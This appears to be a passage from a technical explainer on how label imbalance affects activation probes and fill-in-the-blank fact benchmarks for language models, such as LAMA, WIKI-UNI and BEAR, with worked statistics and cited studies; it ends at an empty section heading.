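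The right proportion depends on the purpose of the test. If a probe will be used to find mentions of politicians in news articles, the relevant proportion is the share of mentions in those articles that refer to politicians, because the fraction of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct depends on it. If the question is whether a model's activations distinguish politicians from other people, none of these proportions is more correct than the others. An even split is a reasonable choice in that case, since always guessing the same label would be only 50% accurate and both error rates can be estimated with similar precision.

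### Moving a probe from one split to another

A probe trained on evenly split data can perform badly on uneven data even if the activations are just as informative. The reason lies in the bias b. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a person with activation h is a politician:

ln[P(yes | h) / P(no | h)] = ln[f₁(h) / f₀(h)] + ln[π / (1 − π)]

Here f₁(h) is how common the activation h is among politicians, f₀(h) is how common it is among other people, and π is the prevalence of politicians in the data. Only the last term depends on π. A logistic regression estimates the left-hand side as w·h + b, so when π changes, only the bias b needs to change, not the weights w.

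When prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the last term falls from ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2, so the bias should also fall by about 2.2. Suppose the probe's total for someone is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. In a group where only 10% are politicians, the total should be −0.7, which gives a probability of 0.33. Without the correction, the probe would classify this person as a politician, though they probably are not one.

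The effect on a whole test set can be large. Suppose the totals from a probe trained at 50/50 follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2, centred on 2 for politicians and on −2 for everyone else. A tester applies this probe to 100 politicians and 900 others, with and without the correction:

| | Original bias | Bias lowered by 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians found, of 100 | 84 | 46 |
| False alarms, of 900 | 143 | 16 |
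| Accuracy | 0.841 | 0.930 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.841 | 0.721 |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| ROC AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 |

With the original bias, the probe is less accurate than always answering "no", which scores 0.900. The original and corrected probes rank people in exactly the same order, so a tester who looked only at accuracy could miss useful information in the activations. The corrected probe is right more often and gives accurate probabilities. The original is better if finding politicians matters as much as avoiding false alarms on everyone else, as it does in balanced accuracy.

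The correction is exact only if the logistic formula describes the data well and only the share of politicians changes. Using a different kind of negative example would also change f₀(h), and adjusting the bias would then not fully correct the probe.

### Class weights and cut-offs

A tester can leave the data unchanged and give the rarer class more weight during training. A common formula multiplies the loss on each positive example by N/(2n₊) and the loss on each negative by N/(2n₋), where N is the total number of examples. With 100 politicians and 900 others, the weights are 5 and 0.56. Each politician then counts nine times as much as each other person, as if the training set contained nine copies of every politician.

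With balanced class weights, a probe behaves as though it had been trained on a 50/50 split, so it overestimates the probability that someone is a politician in a group with few politicians. Gurnee and colleagues used balanced class weights for all of their classifiers, including those for the 1:5 occupation tasks. They note that weighting the positive class more heavily favours recall over precision. The weights therefore also affect their use of these two measures to diagnose what a probe has found.

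Weights alone can shift that diagnosis, as the bell-curve probe shows. When trained with balanced weights, the probe has a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.51 on 1,000 politicians and 5,000 others. Training it without weights would lower the bias by ln 5, or about 1.6, giving a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.76. Even though the activations are the same, a reader could take the first result as a sign of a concept broader than "politician" and the second as a sign of a narrower one.

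Class weights also make a probe more sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose 2% of non-politicians are labelled "politician" because they share a politician's name. In a dataset of 500 politicians and 500 others, 10 of the 510 "politician" labels are wrong, or 2%. With 100 politicians and 900 others, 18 of 118 are wrong, or 15%, and class weights increase the influence of each wrong label on the probe.

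*Probe, Don't Prompt* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2026) provides an extreme case of label imbalance. It trains probes to detect which of 49 news sources a question refers to, a task that requires little factual knowledge because the question nearly always names the source. Of 2,556 questions, 1,190 refer to TechCrunch, while 26 sources appear fewer than 20 times each and the rarest appears twice. Under the formula above, a question that refers to the rarest source has a weight of 639, compared with 0.5 for a question that does not. When either of the two questions about the rarest source is in the test set, the probe has at most one example of that source to learn from.

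The weights did not make up for the lack of examples. The best model's F1 was 0.97 when Poliakov and Shvai pooled all the answers, but 0.89 when they averaged over sources. A plain text search for the names scored 0.96 pooled and 0.94 averaged, so the probe was slightly better overall but worse on the rare sources.

Weights can also have less effect than the formula suggests. Each layer of the largest Pythia model in the study by Gurnee and colleagues has 16,384 neurons, more than twice the number of passages in any of the Wikidata datasets. A probe with more inputs than examples can usually classify the whole training set correctly, which leaves no training mistakes for the weights to penalise. In practice, Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed the choice to the 1,024 neurons whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

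A simpler remedy is to change only the probe's cut-off. For a probe trained at 50/50 and applied at a prevalence of π, a cut-off of 1 − π gives the same answers as correcting the bias. At 10% prevalence, the tester would answer "yes" only when p is above 0.9. Poliakov and Shvai instead tried 18 cut-offs and kept the one with the best F1. The chosen cut-off was between 0.70 and 0.80 for all four of their models. One would expect a high cut-off after training with balanced weights.

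Searching for a cut-off requires labelled examples that are not part of the final test. Poliakov and Shvai chose their cut-off using the same predictions they reported results on, and they acknowledge that this makes their scores slightly optimistic.

### Downsampling

Downsampling means discarding examples of the more common class until the two classes are equal. It is easy to do and makes training faster, but it wastes data. The amount of waste depends on how precisely the remaining examples show the difference between the classes. If activations vary equally within each class, the variance of the estimated difference between the class averages is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋. An uneven dataset is then as informative as an evenly split one with this many examples:

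4 · n₊ · n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

For 100 politicians and 900 others, the formula gives 360. Discarding 800 of the others leaves 200 people, so the tester loses a little under half of the information. Balancing the classes this way never loses more than half, however many examples the tester discards, because the smaller class limits the precision with or without them.

*Probing Chemical Language Models* uses downsampling, though its labels concern parts of molecules rather than facts about people. The researchers sampled 100,000 molecules for training and kept every substructure that occurred at least 200 times. For a substructure that occurred exactly 200 times, downsampling would leave only 400 molecules. By the formula above, the full dataset would have been equivalent to about 800 balanced molecules, so discarding the other 99,600 would lose only about half the information.

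The researchers left the test sets at their natural split and report that downsampling the training data substantially improved the scores. Some of that improvement may come from the bias term rather than from better weights, since they measured macro F1, which depends on a cut-off. Comparing ROC AUC with and without downsampling would separate the two explanations.

Testing at the natural split can also produce a low macro F1 for rare substructures, even when the probe classifies most molecules correctly. Suppose 200 of 20,000 test molecules contain a substructure, and a probe trained on balanced data classifies 90% of each class correctly. It finds 180 of the 200 but also wrongly flags 1,980 molecules that lack the substructure. Its macro F1 is therefore only 0.55, compared with 0.50 for always answering "no".

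The study also notes that downsampling gives each substructure a subset of molecules with its own size and composition. Differences between substructures may therefore partly reflect the training data. The same would happen if a tester downsampled each occupation separately, since the probe for a rare occupation would learn from fewer people.

Instead of discarding data, a tester can copy minority examples, which has nearly the same effect as using class weights. The copying has to come after the split into training and test sets, or copies of the same passage will end up in both.

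### Does the split change the conclusions?

Researchers often use probes to compare models, and a change in the label split matters more if it changes which model scores higher. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested this on seven older methods of turning a sentence into a vector, from averaged word vectors to BERT. They probed the vectors for grammatical properties. For four yes-or-no tasks, they trained probes on data with label splits of 1:5 and 1:10 and compared the methods' scores with those from evenly split data.

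The scores correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for detecting swapped words and subject-verb agreement, but the correlation was typically zero for detecting passive sentences and plural subjects. Correlations were slightly weaker at 1:10 than at 1:5.

A correlation over seven points is very uncertain, however. Elsewhere in the paper, Eger and colleagues counted a correlation as zero whenever its p-value was above 0.2. With seven points, that includes any correlation below about 0.55, so if they applied the same rule here, the "zero" results may hide moderate agreement. The bias could also explain part of the change if they kept the test data balanced and used a measure that depends on a cut-off. They judged label balance less critical than the amount of training data and the type of classifier, but still kept their later datasets as balanced as they could. That was not always possible in languages with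 less data, and their Turkish dataset for passive sentences had a 6:1 split.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on newer models. Of their 113 tasks, 30 come from the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues. Of these, 21 are about word pairs and nine are about people (six on occupations and one each on sex, living status and political party). Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positives in the training data from 5% to 95% in five-point steps, and gave the test set the same share each time. They scored the probes by ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of positives or the probe's bias. Apart from chance variation in the test set, a change in the score must therefore come from how well the probe learned to rank the examples.

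Researchers have asked whether sparse autoencoders help probes when labels are uneven. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope each number corresponds to a recognisable concept. If one of them stood for "politician", a probe could learn to use it from a few examples, whereas a probe on the original activation would have to estimate thousands of weights.

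To test this, they compared two toolkits. The first contained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The second added probes that used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the classes. For each task and split, they picked the method with the best ROC AUC on validation data and recorded its score on the test set. This shows how much a practitioner would gain from adding the autoencoder probes, without the advantage autoencoders would get if the winner were picked on the test set.

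The larger toolkit did not meaningfully improve performance on average at any of the 19 splits, and the same was true for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. On evenly split data with plenty of examples, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, called their results "substantially more negative" than those in one of their earlier posts in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*.

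The procedure picked autoencoder probes more often at the most uneven splits, probably by chance rather than because they have an advantage there, since the test scores did not improve. With 1,024 training examples, a fifth of them used for validation, a split with 5% positives leaves only about 10 positives for choosing between methods. The standard error of a ROC AUC of 0.95 is then about 0.05, by a standard approximation, compared with 0.016 for an even split. Differences between good methods are often smaller than 0.05.

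The formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much an uneven split harms an ordinary probe, which the comparison of toolkits does not measure. At a 5% share, 1,024 training examples are about as informative as 194 evenly split ones, so the probe should perform as if it had lost four-fifths of its data. At the 1:5 split of the occupation tasks, they are worth about 569. The split of the occupation dataset is therefore a modest handicap for training. It mainly affects how to read the results, because a probe can reach 83% accuracy without learning anything about politicians.

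## What happens to fill-in-the-blank fact tests when a few answers dominate?

A cloze test has no training step, so uneven labels cannot shift a bias term as they do in an activation probe. A model can still gain points by guessing common answers, and the best-studied example of such a test is LAMA, the benchmark by Petroni and colleagues.

### How skewed LAMA is

Most later work uses only the part of LAMA taken from the T-REx collection, which covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each, about 34,000 in total. In a few relations, such as countries and their capitals, nearly every question has a different answer, but in many others a few answers dominate. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) calculated that the most common answer is correct for 22.0% of the questions in an average relation, and that the five most common cover 48.0%.

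Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) report in *BEAR* that when LAMA asks which continent a place is in, the answer is "Antarctica" 72% of the time. They attribute this to random sampling from Wikidata, which gives an islet the same chance of selection as France. Wikidata has entries for many minor geographical features, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island near the Antarctic coast, that are rarely mentioned outside encyclopedias. LAMA's limit to single-token answers probably made the imbalance worse, because it excludes every fact whose answer is "North America" or "South America".

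Other relations also have a dominant answer. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that "jazz" is the answer to more than 70% of the questions about musical genre. *DLAMA* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) found that French was the answer to 60% of the questions about people's native language in mLAMA, a translation of LAMA into 53 languages.

They also give an example of how hard such scores are to interpret. On questions about religion, a multilingual version of BERT scored 54.6% with Russian prompts. Always answering "Islam" would score about the same, since that is the correct answer to 53.7% of the English questions. With English prompts, the same model scored 1.5%. The English template, "[subject] is affiliated with the [object] religion", fits answers such as "Christian" or "Muslim", while the answer key nearly always has "Christianity" or "Islam". Neither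 score is a good estimate of how often the model had learned the subject's religion.

### BERT's lead over a constant answer

Always giving each relation's most common answer scores 22.0% on LAMA. With the hand-written templates, BERT-large scored 30.4% in tests by Cao and colleagues, and the smaller BERT-base scored 31.3% in tests by Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (*LM-PUB-QUIZ*, 2025). Both models date from 2018, but the problem of interpreting their scores arises for any model tested on questions with skewed answers.

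The baseline takes the most common answer from the test data, which is information that BERT lacks, and BERT's own default answer may be a different word. A lead of eight or nine points therefore doesn't mean that BERT recalled about 9% of the facts and guessed the rest. Xu and colleagues found that BERT-base would score only 5.2% if it ignored the subject and always gave the answer that the template favoured most.

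Skewed answers can also raise the score of a model that does use the subject. Suppose a model can infer from a name that someone is French but has not learned the person's birthplace. If it then always answers "Paris", it will often be right on a dataset full of people born in Paris, and rarely right on one with equal numbers of people born in each French city. A constant-answer baseline does not detect this kind of guessing.

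### Equal answers in WIKI-UNI

To test how much the skew mattered, Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations in which all the answers to a relation are equally common. For each relation, they sampled 50,000 facts with single-token answers from Wikidata and removed those whose answers were missing from the models' vocabularies. They then found the median number of facts per answer, dropped every answer with fewer facts than that, and randomly removed facts from the others until each had the median number.

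If five cities had 500, 60, 20, 5 and 1 facts, for example, the median would be 20, and the dataset would keep 20 facts for each of the three largest. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA. Its results for BERT-large were very different:

| Average over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the most common correct answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
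| Share of BERT's most frequent answer among all its answers | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| Share of BERT's five most frequent answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Precision at one | 30.36% | 16.47% |

BERT's precision fell by almost half, but the mix of answers it gave hardly changed. For all three kinds of template that Cao and colleagues tried, the correlation between its answer proportions on the two datasets was above 0.8 in more than half of the relations. The precision of RoBERTa-large, a similar model, fell from 23.65% to 13.59%.

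On WIKI-UNI, five words per relation made up 52.2% of BERT's answers, but no five words can be correct for more than 7.8% of the questions. At least 44% of BERT's answers were therefore wrong because it repeated a few words too often.

Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT and similar models could not serve as reliable knowledge bases, and BERT's precision of 16% on the balanced dataset, WIKI-UNI, is clearly too low for that. They also argued that earlier scores measured how well the templates fitted LAMA's answers rather than how much the models knew, but this conclusion is too strong. The best constant answer scores 22.0% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, and BERT's lead over it grew from 8.3 points to 14.8. BERT was right about ten times as often as a constant answer on WIKI-UNI, which it could not have achieved without using the subject.

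### Hiding the subject

Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well as the answer, as in "___ was born in ___", and recorded the probabilities that BERT gave for the second blank. Without the subject, these probabilities depend only on the template. In more than half of the relations, they had a correlation above 0.6 with the answers that BERT gave on WIKI-UNI when the subject was included. Cao and colleagues described this behaviour as "guided guessing", in which the template determines the likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence.

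The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. If it was computed over the whole vocabulary, some correlation would arise just because BERT assigns high probability to place names in both cases. A model may also have a strong default answer but give a different answer when it recognises the subject.

When Ploner and colleagues replaced place names with generic subjects such as "it" or "the region", Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, favoured Europe as the continent even more strongly than the older GPT-2 did. With real place names, and with each of six continents the correct answer equally often, Mistral was right 98% of the time and GPT-2 62%. A model's preference with a generic subject therefore shows which answer it will lean towards when it is unsure, but not how often it is unsure. BERT's repetition of the same wrong answers on WIKI-UNI is the evidence that it often fell back on its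 defaults.

### Templates that fit the answers

Researchers had found templates that scored better on LAMA than the hand-written ones, either by mining text or by an automatic search that used training facts. Cao and colleagues asked whether these templates elicited more knowledge or just fit LAMA's answer proportions more closely. They measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is the sum over all answers y of P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

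They compared LAMA's true answers with the probabilities that BERT-large gave when the subject was hidden. The hand-written templates had a divergence of 12.27 and a precision of 30.36%. The mined templates had a lower divergence, 10.40, and a precision of 39.49%. For the automatically searched ones, the values were 10.27 and 40.36%. Three averages cannot establish much, but some of the individual templates are striking:

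| Relation | Hand-written template | Precision | Mined template | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | "x used to work in y" | 11.01% | "x was born in y" | 40.25% |
| Citizenship | "x is y citizen" | 0.00% | "x returned to y" | 43.58% |
| Instance of | "x is a y" | 30.15% | "x is a small y" | 52.60% |

The first row is the best evidence for overfitting. A template about where someone was born should elicit a workplace less well than one about where they worked, yet its precision was almost four times as high. The divergence fell from 19.07 to 2.21, so the birth template's default predictions were close to the correct proportions. Some of the gain may be because people often work where they were born.

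The citizenship row has a simpler explanation. "Steve Jobs is ___ citizen" calls for an adjective such as "American", but the answer key lists country names. A prompt with "returned to" calls for a country, so BERT's answer can match the key.

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the hand-written templates but put ten completed examples before each question, none of which contained the correct answer. Precision on citizenship rose by 43.37 points, almost exactly as much as with the mined template, and the share of answers that were countries rose by 84 points. Across all relations, the examples raised precision from 30.36% to 36.23%. The examples hardly helped BERT choose among answers of the right type, as the correct answer's rank within its type improved for 33% of the questions and worsened for 31%.

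A better template can therefore raise a LAMA score in at least two ways. It can make clear what kind of answer is wanted, which removes an unfair obstacle, or it can favour answers that are common in the dataset. Only the second is a form of guessing. The KL divergence does not distinguish the two, because a template that draws adjectives instead of countries also matches the distribution of correct answers poorly.

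### How much of the fall comes from guessing?

WIKI-UNI also covers different entities from LAMA, so the fall from 30.36% to 16.47% doesn't measure guessing alone. The subjects in LAMA all have Wikipedia pages, and Wikipedia was part of BERT's training text. Cao and colleagues took the WIKI-UNI facts directly from Wikidata, which has entries for many people and places without a Wikipedia page. BERT may have done worse on those entities because its training text included nothing about them.

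Xu and colleagues provide a way to estimate the share of guessing. They ran each question twice, once with the subject and once with the subject hidden, and took the vector that the model's last layer produced at the blank. Subtracting one vector from the other should remove the preference that comes from the template:

corrected vector = vector with the subject − vector with the subject hidden

They then converted the corrected vector into scores for the possible answers as usual. Their precision figures are higher than those of Cao and colleagues because the model had to choose from a list of answers of the right type. With the hand-written templates, they found:

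| Model | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | Gap | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI, corrected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.1% | 20.0% | 17.1 | 32.4% | 24.2% | 8.2 |
| BERT-large | 38.7% | 22.6% | 16.1 | 32.2% | 26.1% | 6.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 36.4% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 30.7% | 24.0% | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.9% | 27.5% | 24.4 | 48.4% | 31.9% | 16.5 |

The correction lowered scores on LAMA, where the template's bias toward certain answers had helped, and raised them on WIKI-UNI, where it had hurt. It closed slightly more than half of the gap between the two datasets for the three older models and about a third of it for Llama 2, a much larger model from 2023. These shares are rough because the correction is probably imprecise. If it did remove exactly the template's bias, the remaining 6 to 16 points must have other causes, such as less familiar entities and longer lists of possible answers.

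Scores can also drop sharply on a dataset with unbalanced answers. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) built WD-KNOWN from the same 41 relations. They randomly sampled up to 100,000 subjects per relation from Wikidata, whether or not the subjects had a Wikipedia page, and collected over 3.9 million facts. WD-KNOWN's answers are slightly more concentrated than LAMA's, with an average entropy of 0.67 against 0.76, so guessing common answers should work at least as well as it does on LAMA.

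BERT's score was its recall at 90% precision, which is the share of facts it recovered when its answers were taken from most to least confident until precision dropped below 90%. For products and their manufacturers, recall was 0.86 on LAMA and 0.03 on WD-KNOWN. For software and its developers, it fell from 0.64 to 0.04, and for organisations and their headquarters from 0.52 to 0.04. For people and their native languages, it fell only from 0.68 to 0.61, probably because a person's name is often enough to guess the language.

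Answer length, as well as the obscurity of the subjects, contributes to these falls. Nearly half of the facts in WD-KNOWN have answers of more than one token, which BERT could not produce in this test, while all of LAMA's answers are single tokens. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the whole difference between LAMA and WIKI-UNI to answer balance. A cleaner test would keep LAMA's questions, and therefore the same entities, but score them by the macro average over answers.

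### BEAR and the ranking of whole sentences

Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to correct several of LAMA's faults at once. Instead of leaving a blank, a tester writes out one complete sentence for every possible answer and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them. For the capital of Uganda, a small example has four sentences, ending in "Kampala", "Thimphu", "Buenos Aires" and "Bandar Seri Begawan". The score of a sentence with tokens x₁, …, xₙ is its log-likelihood:

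log P(x) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the example, the Kampala sentence scores −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8. Kampala ranks first, so the model gets the question right. Answers can have any number of tokens. The method also works for models such as BERT, which fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. For these models, the tester scores each token in turn by hiding it and any later tokens of the same word, then adds up the tokens' log-probabilities.

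The standard BEAR dataset has 7,731 questions on 60 relations. In 46 of them, several subjects share an answer, and each of the 5 to 25 possible answers is correct equally often. In the other 14, every subject has its own answer. Wiland and colleagues removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its manufacturer, and kept only relations with one correct answer per subject. They wrote three templates for each relation and averaged the scores.

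They tested 22 models, released between 2018 and early 2024. They also built a larger version of the dataset, BEAR-big, with 40,916 questions, less famous entities and longer lists of answers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Parameters | BEAR | BEAR-big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 66.9% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 65.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 63.7% | 39.5% |
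| OPT-30B | 30 billion | 47.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 26.2% | 12.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 21.5% | 11.1% |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 19.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-2 | 137 million | 13.5% | 6.4% |
| Random choice | – | 4.7% | 2.5% |

These models are all old now, so the table doesn't show what current models know. It shows that models' scores can still differ widely when the answers are balanced. Llama 2 13B got two-thirds of the BEAR questions right, while random guessing would have got one in twenty, so favoring a few common answers can't explain its score.

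Low scores are harder to interpret. Wiland and colleagues also tested two versions of BioGPT, which has the same design as GPT-2 but was trained only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. They scored 10.8% and 13.6%. These texts contain little about bridges, films or footballers, so a model can apparently score well above 4.7% through loose associations between words. The smallest GPT-2's score of 13.5% is therefore weak evidence that it knew much about the subjects.

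LAMA and BEAR scores differ partly because of the format. When Ploner and colleagues tested BERT-base on LAMA's T-REx questions, it scored 31.3% filling in the blank from its whole vocabulary and 40.5% ranking complete sentences. Ranking was easier because the list of options rules out answers of the wrong type. On BEAR, also with ranking, it scored 18.4%, less than half as much, because the questions were much harder.

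The continent questions show the effect of balance most clearly. Always answering "Antarctica" scores 72% on LAMA but only 17% on BEAR, where each of six continents is the answer equally often. RoBERTa-base scored 45% and GPT-2 62% on BEAR's continent questions. Those scores are clearly better than chance on BEAR, but on LAMA they would have been worse than a constant answer.

Wording still affects scores when the answers are balanced. BERT-base got 63% of BEAR's questions about capitals right with the template "[X] is the capital of [Y]" and 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, that switching between equivalent templates could raise BERT-large's score from 3.9% to 65.4% on the LAMA relation for the languages people speak. BEAR averages over three templates, which makes its score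 less dependent on any one phrasing, but a model may know many facts that none of the three elicits.

### Later uses of BEAR

BEAR is now mostly a tool for experiments on how models learn facts. LM-Pub-Quiz, a software package Ploner and colleagues released in 2025, can run the test at intervals while a model trains. In one experiment, they continued to train BERT-base on scientific abstracts and repeatedly tested it on LAMA's T-REx questions. After four rounds, the model retained 4% of its original accuracy at filling in blanks and 39% of its original accuracy at ranking sentences. By the end of the experiment, its first suggestions for Marie Curie's native language were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". The blank-filling score exaggerated the loss of facts because the model had learned to expect the phrases of scientific writing.

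*From Data to Knowledge*, a 2025 paper on how efficiently models learn facts, supplements BEAR with counts of how often each fact occurs in the model's training text. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses BEAR's questions to test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses them to evaluate methods for tracing a model's answer back to the texts it learned from, and limits the test to facts that the model had a fair chance to learn.

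In *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) set out to fix two technical drawbacks of the ranking method. One is that it is slow when there are many possible answers, because the model must process every subject with every answer. They estimated that testing the smallest GPT-2 on 93,003 questions with about 41,000 candidates each would take 330 days on one graphics card.

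The method also tends to rank short names higher, because each additional token lowers a name's log-likelihood. In a test with 948 candidates from WordNet, a database of word meanings, the number of tokens in the correct answer had a correlation of about 0.5 with its rank. On BEAR's own questions, this preference cannot raise the score much, since short answers are correct no more often than long ones. It can still cause a model to miss a long answer even when it has learned the fact.

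Their alternative, DEER, computes one vector for each question and one for each candidate, then ranks the candidates by how similar the vectors are. This reduced the 330 days to 16 minutes and removed the correlation with length. However, scores from the two kinds of test are not interchangeable. For OPT-6.7B on WordNet facts, DEER ranked the right answer first on 9% of questions, while a LAMA-style test did so on 22%. The right answer was in the top ten on 35% of questions with DEER and 36% with the LAMA-style test.

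### Balancing regions instead of answers

The facts in a test can also be unevenly spread across countries. Keleg and Magdy found that 63.6% of the facts in 26 LAMA relations involving people or places concerned 21 Western countries, compared with 57.1% in T-REx as a whole. They suggest that the single-token rule widened the difference, since it may favour names that are common in English text.

Keleg and Magdy's benchmark, DLAMA, has 78,259 facts on 20 relations in three sets. Each set pairs Western countries with Arab, Asian or South American ones, with up to 1,000 facts per relation on each side. To avoid obscure or unreliable entries, they chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles.

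An overall score hides differences between regions. On the Arab–Western set, an English BERT scored 27.5% on Arab facts and 31.3% on Western ones, while an Arabic model scored 33.6% and 23.0%. The ranking of the two models would therefore depend on how many facts from each region the test contained. However, models do not always do better on facts from their own region. On the Asian–Western set, the English BERT scored 38.3% on Asian facts and 31.9% on Western ones.

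A few answers can dominate a test even when it has the same number of facts for each region. All 22 Arab countries in DLAMA have Arabic as an official language, so a model that always answers "Arabic" is right every time. The English BERT scored 88.9% on the original language of Western films and other works, but 36.1% for Arab ones. It answered "English" for 44.6% of the Arab works, so much of its success on Western works may come from defaulting to "English". DLAMA is useful because comparing the regions reveals this default, which would raise the model's score on a test with only Western works.

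### What balancing costs

A balanced test leaves out much of the knowledge base. Wiland and colleagues started with 234 relations and removed two-thirds of them by hand. They dropped some because too few answers had enough subjects to form a balanced set, and others because the facts change over time, as with people's place of residence, or because Wikidata's lists of answers are often incomplete. The remaining 78 relations make up BEAR-big, and the standard version leaves out another 18. WIKI-UNI kept all 41 of LAMA's relations but lost the rarer answers in each. Seven of its relations account for more than half of its facts, so an average over all the facts would mostly reflect those seven.

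Balanced tests can also end up with unusually famous subjects. For the standard version of BEAR, Wiland and colleagues excluded entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, then preferred the most viewed of the rest. This avoids obscure subjects such as Umber Island, but it makes the test easier. Llama 2 13B scored 66.9% on BEAR and 42.0% on BEAR-big. Accuracy from random guessing differs by only about two points between the tests, so most of the gap must come from BEAR-big's less familiar entities, the more similar options in its longer answer lists, and its different mix of relations.

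For these reasons, a BEAR score does not estimate how often a model would be right about a fact drawn at random from Wikidata, and WD-KNOWN is better suited to that question. Veseli and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could fill gaps in Wikidata, where some answers are common and most subjects are obscure. For that purpose, a correct guess based on a common answer is as useful as any other correct answer. However, a model may then score high while knowing little about individual subjects. Always giving the most common answer had an average precision of 0.18 on WD-KNOWN, almost as high as on LAMA.

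A tester can partly avoid the choice by reporting the model's accuracy separately for each correct answer. As with a yes-or-no probe, overall accuracy is the average of these accuracies, weighted by how common each answer is.

Suppose a model correctly places 95% of Antarctic locations and 50% of locations on each of the other five continents. In LAMA, Antarctica is the answer 72% of the time, so the model's overall accuracy would be 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.50, or 0.82. If all six continents had equal shares, it would be 0.58. Anyone with the accuracy for each continent can calculate the overall accuracy for any mix.

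Reweighting works only if the subjects that share an answer are of the same kind in both datasets. Reweighting BEAR's rates for famous places would not give a model's accuracy on all the places in Wikidata, because its training data may include Mount Everest but not the name of a minor Antarctic island.

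## Can a probe learn the answers from its own training labels?

Activation probes and tuned prompts are fitted to labelled facts, and they can learn the class prior from those labels. The tester may then credit the language model with knowledge that came from the labels. An entity-disjoint split doesn't prevent this, because the class prior is about the same in the training and test sets.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) measured the size of this effect on LAMA and introduced OptiPrompt, a method of tuning prompts. Each prompt consists of the subject's name, a few vectors in place of ordinary words, and a blank. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to make the right answers to the training facts as probable as possible, while BERT's weights stay fixed. Five vectors of 768 numbers each give the prompt 3,840 adjustable numbers, so it can learn from labels much as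 an activation probe does.

OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on LAMA with BERT-base, compared with 31.1% for the hand-written templates and 42.2% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for a sequence of words. These scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from BERT.

### Predicting facts without a language model

Researchers had assumed that facts about some entities reveal nothing about others, so knowing that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with two simple classifiers that involve no language model. They fitted both to about 1,000 Wikidata facts per relation, none of which appear in LAMA.

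The first classifier uses only the class prior. It gives every subject the most common answer in the training facts, and it was right on 17.3% of LAMA questions in an average relation. The second is a naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the tokens w₁, …, wₙ of the subject's name. It gives each possible answer o this score and picks the highest:

score(o) = P(o) · P(w₁ | o) · … · P(wₙ | o)

P(o) is the answer's share of the training facts, and P(w | o) is how often the token w occurs in the names of subjects with that answer. The classifier adds one to every count so an unseen token does not reduce the score to zero. Naive Bayes scored 24.6%. On manufacturers, it scored 62.0%, compared with 8.9% for the class prior, because the names of products such as the Chevrolet Impala include the maker's name.

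The class prior's 17.3% is lower than the 22.0% majority baseline in the previous section, although both come from always giving one answer per relation. The majority baseline uses the most common answer in the LAMA questions, as Petroni and colleagues did, while the class prior uses the most common answer in the training facts, which is sometimes different. For example, if most of the training subjects are politicians and most of the test subjects are actors, the class prior answers "politician" for every test subject and is wrong about most of them.

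Nearly all of the gap comes from the 16 relations in which a subject can have several answers, such as occupation. On those, the class prior scored 11.0% and the test-set baseline scored 22.0%. On the 23 relations with one answer per subject, such as place of birth, the two scores were almost equal, at 23.2% and 23.9%. The test-set baseline is the right one for checking whether a score beats every constant answer, but the class prior, which comes from the training set, is a better estimate of what a probe could have gained from its labels.

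### Tuning prompts on a model without facts

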